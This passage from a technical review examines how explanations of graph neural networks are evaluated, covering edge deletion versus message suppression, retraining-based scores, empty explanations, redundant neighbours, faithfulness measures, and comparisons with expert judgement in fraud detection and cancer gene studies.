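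Llorente and colleagues trace this to how information travels in a two-layer network without self-loops. Paper P gets its own words back through a neighbour Q, but Q's words reach P only if the two share a neighbour. If they don't, changing Q's words has no effect on the prediction and the gradient is zero, but deleting Q stops P's words from returning through Q. GNNExplainer uses gradients to learn its mask and misses the same neighbours. The problem is much smaller in the GAT, probably because the attention weights also depend on Q's features, so those features can affect the prediction in another way.

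Q's class does not directly affect this role. Q could belong to any field, or have no words at all, and still pass P's own words back to P. Even so, label agreement would credit or penalise the explainer for choosing Q according to Q's class.

The missing neighbours also distort comparisons between explainers. PGExplainer gives every neighbour a score above zero, so its deletion curve falls to 17%, while the curve for saliency maps stops at 61%. On the PubMed GCN without self-loops, PGExplainer has the best loyalty (0.74, against 0.77 for GNNExplainer) and the worst inverse loyalty (0.72, against 0.97). It appears to have the best loyalty because it scores every neighbour, even though it ranks them poorly. Llorente and colleagues advise against using gradient-based explainers on networks without self-loops.

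### Deleting a link or silencing it

A neighbour can be removed in two ways, which Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) call structural deletion and message suppression in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*. Structural deletion removes the link, so the network recomputes how much weight each remaining neighbour gets. Message suppression leaves the link in place but sets its message to zero.

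The earlier example of a class-A node with ten neighbours shows how much this can matter. The network averages its neighbours' contributions, which are 2 for each of eight class-B neighbours, 0 for the class-A neighbour and −1 for the class-C neighbour. The score for class A is 1.5. Removing one neighbour changes it as follows:

| Neighbour removed | Score if silenced | Score if deleted |
|---|---|---|
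| One class-B neighbour | 1.30 | 1.44 |
| The class-A neighbour | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| The class-C neighbour | 1.60 | 1.78 |

Deleting a neighbour raises the weight of the other nine from 1/10 to 1/9. The class-A neighbour contributed nothing, yet deleting it changes the score by 0.17, three times as much as deleting a class-B neighbour. An evaluator who used only the size of the change, as is done with loyalty probabilities, would wrongly conclude that the same-class neighbour mattered more. Keeping the sign avoids this mistake, because only deleting a class-B neighbour lowers the score.

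Di Mauro and colleagues tested how often the choice between deleting and silencing links matters in trained networks. They used integrated gradients to build two rankings of the links, one based on deletion and one on silencing, and tested each ranking both ways. For GIN, which adds up messages with fixed weights, the two tests agreed to within 0.00001, as expected from theory. For GCN and GATv2, they could evaluate 11 combinations of network and dataset. In nine of these, each ranking scored higher on the test that matched how it was built. With GNNExplainer, this happened in only four of the 11.

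All these tasks classify whole graphs, so the size of the effect for node classification is unknown. Di Mauro and colleagues don't consider either kind of removal to be the correct one. But PyG's version of GNNExplainer silences messages, so an evaluator who deletes links is testing its explanations with a different kind of removal from the one used to produce them.

### Graphs the network has never seen

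A common objection to deletion tests is that they produce graphs unlike any in the training data. A prediction may then change because the graph is unfamiliar rather than because it lost important evidence. *GInX-Eval* illustrates this with toxic molecules. When a network received only the parts that explained why a molecule was toxic, its internal representations of them were closer to those of non-toxic molecules.

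The remedy in that study is to let the network adapt. For each fraction $t$ from 10% to 90%, the procedure removes the top-ranked links from all training and test graphs, continues training the network on the reduced graphs, and measures its accuracy. The GInX score is

$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{test accuracy after removing the top } t \text{ of links}.$$

A further score, EdgeRank, gives more credit for early losses:

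$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\,\ldots,\,0.8} (1-t)\,\bigl[\text{GInX}(t+0.1) - \text{GInX}(t)\bigr].$$

A 30-point drop in accuracy adds 0.30 if it happens in the first step but only 0.06 if it happens in the last.

An artificial dataset with planted house and grid patterns shows that the objection is justified. Without further training, the model lost accuracy even when the procedure removed the uninformative links first, but after further training it lost accuracy only when the procedure removed the planted links.

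The results reverse some earlier rankings. Integrated gradients, Occlusion and PGExplainer were among the methods that did no better than random, while GNNExplainer did comparatively well. In the 2022 study, also led by first author Kenza Amara, saliency maps came first and Occlusion second on real graphs. That study used node classification and this one used graph classification, so the retraining may not be the only reason the rankings differ.

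Further training also changes what the test measures, because a network that relied on one group of neighbours can learn to use another. Links that were decisive for the original network may then appear unimportant. On MUTAG, a set of molecules, accuracy was still 85% after half the links were removed at random. The GInX score therefore measures whether the remaining links could replace the missing ones. It is more informative about the data than about why the original network made a particular prediction.

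### The empty explanation

Keep-only tests have a similar problem. In *Zorro*, an explanation is valid if the network still predicts the same class when every feature value outside the explanation is set to zero. This includes the central node's own words unless the explanation selects them. An empty explanation was valid for 8% to 50% of nodes, depending on the network and dataset. With no words anywhere, the network probably predicts the same class for most nodes, so an empty explanation passes for those whose original prediction was also that class.

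RDT-Fidelity, named after rate-distortion theory, replaces the missing values with random ones instead of zeros:

$$\mathcal F(S) = \mathbb E_Z\Bigl[\Phi\bigl(X \odot M + Z \odot (1-M)\bigr) = \Phi(X)\Bigr].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the network's prediction, $X$ the features, $M$ a table with a 1 for each selected value and a 0 for every other, and $Z$ a table of values drawn at random from the dataset. Suppose a network predicts class 1 whenever four numbers add up to at least zero. The empty explanation, which selects none of them, is valid if all four are set to zero, because their sum is then zero. But if one is replaced by −1 and the others stay at zero, the prediction changes. Averaging over many random replacements reveals this weakness.

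| GCN on Cora | Validity | RDT-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Empty explanation | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Gradient | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PGExplainer | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Zorro (85% threshold) | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Zorro selects explanations to maximise RDT-Fidelity, so its high RDT-Fidelity score is expected. Its lead in validity is more informative because Zorro does not optimise for validity directly.

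Gradient explanations are hardly better than the empty one, although saliency maps had the best characterization score on real graphs. The two studies differ in that Amara and colleagues remove links, while *Zorro* erases words, including those of the central node.

GNNExplainer's 0.89 is also less impressive than it looks, because its mask must have given practically the same weight to every word. The study measures an explanation's size by its entropy, which for GNNExplainer's word mask is 7.27, the natural logarithm of 1,433, the number of word features in Cora. Zorro's entropy of 1.91 corresponds to about seven words.

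Random replacement doesn't fully answer the objection about unfamiliar inputs, because it draws each word separately and so gives the altered papers combinations of words that no real paper would contain. It also leaves all the links in place, so it can't detect neighbours that matter only because they pass messages on.

### Neighbours that can replace each other

Suppose a prediction holds as long as at least one of two neighbours is present. Deleting either one alone doesn't change the prediction, so Occlusion gives both a score of zero, although deleting both would change it. Shapley values give each neighbour half the credit, because each changes the prediction only if it is added before the other. An explanation with only one of the two is sufficient but not necessary.

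In a homophilous graph, a node often has many neighbours that provide the same evidence. In the linear network with nine supporting neighbours, silencing any seven of them leaves the predicted class unchanged, and any one of them can preserve it when all the others are silent. This redundancy may be why most explainers in the ten-graph comparison found sufficient explanations but few found necessary ones.

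Deleting neighbours cumulatively, as the loyalty measure does, eventually removes every copy of the evidence. The effect then depends on how many neighbours have been deleted. In the hypergraph network of Feng and colleagues, deleting the top neighbour had 12.2 times the effect of random removal, but deleting the top ten had only 3.0 times the effect, because any ten neighbours account for most of the possible effect.

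*Measuring What Matters* reports how many links one has to remove, in order of importance, before the predicted class changes, up to a limit of 100. This number $K$ is called effective compactness. A second measure, pertinence, compares the deletion curve $C$ with curves $C_{\text{rand}}$ from random orderings of the same links:

$$p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[C(k) < C_{\text{rand}}(k)\bigr],$$

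averaged over many random orderings. It is the share of steps at which the explainer's ranking has lowered the output further than a random one. Comparing with chance on the same node makes the score easier to interpret than raw fidelity. A random ranking would score about 0.5, or less if many deletions have no effect, because ties don't count. The study compared eight explainers and found that various widely used ones give much the same explanation each time but do poorly on pertinence, so a consistent ranking need not be a faithful one.

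### What faithfulness scores leave out

*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) proves that faithfulness measures are not interchangeable. An explanation can score highly on one measure and arbitrarily badly on another that differs only in which changes it makes to the graph.

They also show that useless links in an explanation don't change its $\text{fid}_+$. For example, in a one-layer network applied to a chain of nodes, only the link from the second node to the first can affect the first node's prediction. An explanation containing just that link has the same $\text{fid}_+$ as one containing the whole chain, because deleting either cuts the first node off from the others.

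They solve this by deleting a fixed number of links chosen at random from the explanation. If the explanation contains two links, one of them relevant, deleting one link removes the relevant one half the time. If it contains ten links, only one of them relevant, the chance is one in ten, so adding irrelevant links lowers the score. When they tested this on a network that produces its own explanations, enlarging the explanations from the top 30% of links to the top 90% lowered the new score from 0.54 to 0.34, while an existing randomised version of $\text{fid}_+$ rose slightly, from 0.18 to 0.21.

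If a network with $L$ layers always gives different neighbourhoods different representations, the only perfectly faithful explanation of a node's prediction is everything within $L$ links of that node. This explanation is the same whatever the network has learned, and its label agreement would equal the chance level for those nodes because it selects all of them. A useful explanation therefore has to give up some faithfulness to be short, and a faithfulness score means little without the size of the explanation.

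Networks that produce their own explanations can have the same problem. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that such explanations can be entirely unrelated to how the network infers its labels. Di Mauro and colleagues cite that work as evidence that explanations can score well without explaining the model.

### Label agreement and deletion scores for the same explanations

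If label agreement were a good substitute for a deletion test, explanations that do well on one should do well on the other. Two studies come close to testing this. Feng and colleagues report both kinds of evidence for one dataset, but they report label agreement for only a single node and the effect of deletion only as an average.

*Zorro* provides a more useful comparison, though it only tests keeping neighbours. Every explanation in its PubMed analysis had to reach an RDT-Fidelity of 85%, whether its label agreement was high or low. An explanation with low agreement can therefore still preserve the prediction reliably. The analysis doesn't show whether deleting those neighbours would have changed the prediction.

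A direct comparison would be easy on Cora, where the labels are available and Llorente and colleagues have already defined the deletion procedure. For each paper, one would compute the lift in label agreement and the deletion curve from the same ranking, then set aside the papers whose predicted class stays the same even when every neighbour is deleted. If the check works, predictions for the remaining papers should change faster where the lift is higher. Repeating this on a graph with low homophily and high label informativeness would show whether the relationship reverses, as it does in the linear network.

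## Judgements by people and domain knowledge

Label agreement is a quick substitute for asking people whether an explanation makes sense. People take longer, but they can consider neighbours that have no class, labels that may be wrong, and reasons other than similarity. Their approval still measures plausibility, not faithfulness to the model. Fraud detection is a good test case because investigators already review predictions there and fraudsters have a motive to make their neighbourhoods misleading.

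### Fraudsters who link to honest accounts

Fraudsters can look less suspicious by linking to many honest accounts, for instance by posting ordinary reviews. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2020) call this relation camouflage in *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters*. Suppose a network scores an account by averaging the suspiciousness of its neighbours, which is 0.9 for a fraudster and 0.1 for an honest account. A fraudster with two fraudulent neighbours scores 0.9. After it also links to eight honest accounts, its score falls to 0.26 and the network classifies it as honest. The honest accounts caused this mistake, so a faithful explanation ranks them first and has a true agreement of 0 for $k=5$.

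Another network might learn that a new account with many links to reputable ones is suspicious. Honest neighbours would then be the evidence for a correct prediction of fraud, and agreement would again be low.

Dou and colleagues measured how often linked reviews on Yelp share a label. Their dataset has 45,954 reviews, of which Yelp had filtered out 14.5% as spam.

| Link between two reviews | Number of links | Label similarity |
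|---|---|---|
| Same user | 49,315 | 0.90 |
| Same product and month | 573,616 | 0.05 |
| Same product and star rating | 3,402,743 | 0.05 |
| Any of these | 3,846,979 | 0.07 |

Dou and colleagues define label similarity as a share of all links, but they also interpret their value of 0.05 as the share of a spam review's neighbours that are spam. The second reading is more likely, because random links would join two reviews with the same label 75% of the time. On that reading, spam reviews have about a third as many spam neighbours as they would if links were random (0.05 against 0.145). They take this as evidence of camouflage, but it may also have a simpler cause, such as popular products that attract far more ordinary reviews than spam.

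Differences between kinds of link can inflate agreement. An explainer could reach an agreement of about 0.90 on spam reviews by ranking reviews from the same user first, without using the network. As with neighbours at different distances, shuffling within each kind of link removes this advantage.

Dou and colleagues propose CARE-GNN, a network that estimates how suspicious each node is and keeps the neighbours whose estimates are closest to the central node's. On Yelp, it ranked a random spam review above a random ordinary one 76% of the time, compared with 52% for a GCN. Because the filter tends to keep neighbours of the same class, high label agreement in the network's explanations would be weak evidence that an explainer works. The filter may also discard honest neighbours that could have helped identify a fraudster.

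### What eBay's experts rated as important

In *xFraud*, Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared explanations with the judgement of fraud experts. Their graph, like the eBay graph described earlier, links each transaction to details such as its buyer and shipping address. They chose 41 test transactions at random, 18 fraudulent and 23 legitimate, and took the community of nodes and links connected to each. The communities had 1,591 nodes and 3,344 links in total.

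Five experts rated how important each node was to the prediction, from 0 (low) to 2 (high), with at least two experts per node. Their ratings differed considerably. Agreement between pairs of experts averaged 0.53 and ranged from 0.31 to 0.77, on a scale where random ratings scored about 0.

Rao and colleagues gave each link the average rating of its two nodes. They then computed a hit rate, the share of the experts' top $k$ links that were also in the explainer's top $k$. They compared GNNExplainer with 13 centrality measures, which score links by their position in the graph without using the trained network. Edge betweenness, for example, counts the shortest paths that run through a link.

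| Ranking | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.445 | 0.692 | 0.921 |
| Edge betweenness | 0.469 | 0.718 | 0.923 |
| Degree | 0.464 | 0.716 | 0.924 |
| Random | 0.127 | 0.454 | 0.791 |

GNNExplainer's ranking agrees with the experts clearly better than a random ranking does, and Rao and colleagues call this agreement strong. But 11 of the 13 centrality measures match the experts' top five slightly better than GNNExplainer does. These measures don't use the graph neural network, so agreement with experts is not evidence that an explainer has found what the network used.

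The test's scores may also fall in too narrow a range to tell good methods apart. An average community has about 21 links that share the experts' highest rating, and Rao and colleagues break such ties at random. With 21 tied links, even an explainer whose top five all had the highest rating would match only 24% of the experts' top five on average. Chance overlap also raises scores in small communities, especially for larger $k$. Two random lists of ten share, on average, 12% of their links in a community of 82 links, but 83% in a community of 12.

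They also built a hybrid explainer that combines GNNExplainer's weights with edge betweenness, fitted it on 21 communities and tested it on the other 20. They report that it consistently outperforms both, but for the top five links the better of its two versions scored 0.4555 and betweenness alone scored 0.4554. For the top 20, the same version put all its weight on betweenness and still scored 0.0007 higher than betweenness alone, so differences of this size are noise. The largest lead was for the top ten, where the other version scored 0.81 and betweenness scored 0.78.

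Two features of the study make expert agreement harder to interpret. Rao and colleagues chose the node types partly because fraud tends to cluster around them, which favours explanations that connect frauds to frauds. The network also misclassified 14 of the 41 transactions, and the hit rates cover correct and incorrect predictions together. When the network is wrong, a faithful explanation may have to include neighbours that a good investigator would dismiss.

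The eBay case study by Amara and colleagues used a graph with 289,000 nodes, 208,000 of them transactions, which matches the size of the smallest graph in *xFraud*. The study aimed to explain the fraudulent transactions, which made up only 1.48% of the total. Label agreement would also need to be restricted to fraudulent transactions, because two random transactions have the same label 97% of the time. GNNExplainer was far ahead on fidelity in this study, but it only matched centrality on expert agreement in *xFraud*. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but an evaluator who relied only on experts could have missed such a lead.

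### Known cancer genes as a standard

Domain records can replace expert ratings when there are too many nodes to rate. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network to recognise breast cancer from gene activity in 1,222 samples. They placed the measurements on STRING, a network of interacting proteins. Label agreement is undefined here because the task classifies whole samples and genes have no class.

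They used two scores, enrichment and AUC, to test whether explainers assign importance to the neighbourhoods of four well-known cancer genes, TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC. Enrichment compares the importance inside a neighbourhood with the background. AUC is the probability that a gene inside the neighbourhood ranks above one outside it, so a random ranking gets 0.5. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the prediction back through the network one layer at a time and divides it among the inputs.

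| Explainer | Enrichment | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 4.4 to 11.2 | about 0.3 |
| Saliency map | about 2 | about 0.6 |
| LRP | 1.6 to 2.9 | about 0.4 |
| GNNExplainer | below 0.3 | about 0.4 |

Higgins and colleagues see a trade-off between concentrating importance near the cancer genes and ranking all genes well. But an AUC of 0.3 is worse than random, so integrated gradients must give very high scores to a few genes near each cancer gene and rank most of the others low. A biologist who saw only the top of the list would probably think the explanation was good.

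Success on artificial graphs did not fully carry over to the cancer data either. On small graphs with a planted hub, integrated gradients placed 93% of the importance on the right nodes and LRP placed 92%. On the cancer data, LRP's enrichment was far lower than that of integrated gradients.

Integrated gradients gave the four cancer genes a score of zero, and importance peaked among their direct neighbours. Higgins and colleagues designed a hub score that rewards this pattern, then combined the rankings from several explainers. Integrated gradients alone ranked TP53 79th and BRCA1 900th, while the combination with tuned weights ranked them 5th and 72nd. Because the hub score was modelled on these same genes, their high ranks are weak evidence that it finds disease genes in general.

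**Another complication is that the method may be finding well-connected genes, some of which are known cancer genes.** Hub scores from integrated gradients had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the number of links. Higgins and colleagues argue that their combined score depends less on connectedness, because a linear model based on the number of links explains only 2.3% of its variance, compared with 19.6% for integrated gradients. But the combined score is used to rank genes, and its rank correlation with the number of links is higher, at 0.79. Subtracting the linear effect barely changed the positions of the four genes under the tuned score, as expected for such a small effect. Higgins and colleagues call for controls with similar numbers of links.

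Higgins and colleagues also checked which biological processes the top 100 genes belong to. Integrated gradients mostly selected genes for protein production, and saliency maps selected genes for nerve signalling. The combined score selected immune and growth-signalling genes. The researchers count this in its favour because these genes fit breast cancer better. But the network may have relied on the protein-production genes, which they concede could carry information about the disease. In that case, the combined score's explanation would be more plausible but less faithful than the one from integrated gradients.

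### Matching human reasons without affecting the prediction

Rathee and colleagues tested plausibility and faithfulness on the same data. They used movie reviews in which people had marked the passages that justify a positive or negative verdict, and turned each review into a graph of words for a network to classify. They scored each explanation against the marked words using F1, which considers a fixed selection of words, and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which uses the whole ranking.

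To measure faithfulness, they used probability versions of the two fidelity measures described earlier. The predicted probability should drop little when only the explanation is kept and a lot when it is removed. CAM and GradCAM, in the table, score nodes by their representations in the network's last layer.

| Explainer (GCN) | F1 | AUPRC | Drop when only the explanation remains | Drop without the explanation |
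|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.56 | −0.01 |
| Gradient | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| GradCAM | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.29 |

CAM matched the human reasons best by F1, but it was one of the least faithful explainers, since removing the words it chose hardly affected the prediction. Integrated gradients matched the human reasons less well, but the words it chose mattered far more to the prediction.

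GradCAM complicates this because it had the best AUPRC but the worst F1, so which explainer agrees best with people depends on the score. By AUPRC, it was the most plausible method and also quite faithful, so plausibility and faithfulness can occur together.

People can prefer an unfaithful explanation because they compare it with their own reasons for the prediction. They know which words make a review negative, but they can't see which words the network used. Rathee and colleagues point out that a poor match with human reasons may be due to the network or the explainer. Low label agreement has the same two possible causes.

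### A rule that looked wrong

In a user study in *GnnXemplar*, 60 people compared two presentations of the same explanation, one as text and one as a drawing of the graph. Each person answered five questions, and they chose the text in 200 of 300 comparisons. The preference was weakest (36 to 24) for a question with a deliberately small and simple drawing. Both versions had the same content, so the study is useful evidence about presentation but could not test whether people recognise a faithful explanation.

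The same work, *GnnXemplar*, explains whole classes with written rules. One rule described the inactive users in the Questions dataset as having inactive neighbours, although they mostly link to active ones. Anyone who knew the data might have expected otherwise and wrongly rejected the rule.

When the researchers drew the neighbourhoods with the network's predictions instead of the true labels, they found that the network had classified the neighbours as inactive too. The rule correctly described the network's behaviour and revealed a mistake by the network. For such a node, true agreement would be low and predicted agreement high.

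The researchers conclude that the network had learned a false pattern of homophily. The rule is weaker evidence for this because a language model wrote it from summaries that included the neighbours' predicted classes. The rule shows that predictions of "inactive" occur together, but not that one neighbour's class influenced another's.

### What investigators saw beyond the labels

The case studies in *xFraud* show what experts can add. In one, the network gave a legitimate transaction a 97% probability of fraud. The shipping address was linked to many fraudulent transactions, but eBay's investigators found the account legitimate. The explanation highlighted the address, which seems a reasonable way to explain the network's mistake. Label agreement could not assess that choice, because addresses have no label.

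In another case, the network correctly flagged a transaction sent to a warehouse that many buyers used, some for fraud and some for purchases recorded as legitimate. The investigators suggested two reasons for the mixture. Banks may report stolen cards late or never, so some of the "legitimate" purchases may be undetected fraud. Or fraudsters may have made genuine purchases first to build up trust, the kind of camouflage that Dou and colleagues describe.

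Label agreement would penalise the explainer for all those purchases. In the first interpretation the labels are wrong, and in the second they are right but the purchases are still part of the fraud. The investigators could suggest both because they know how banks and fraudsters behave, though they needed more evidence to confirm the second. Neither interpretation shows whether the network relied on the warehouse, and Rao and colleagues would need a deletion test to find out.
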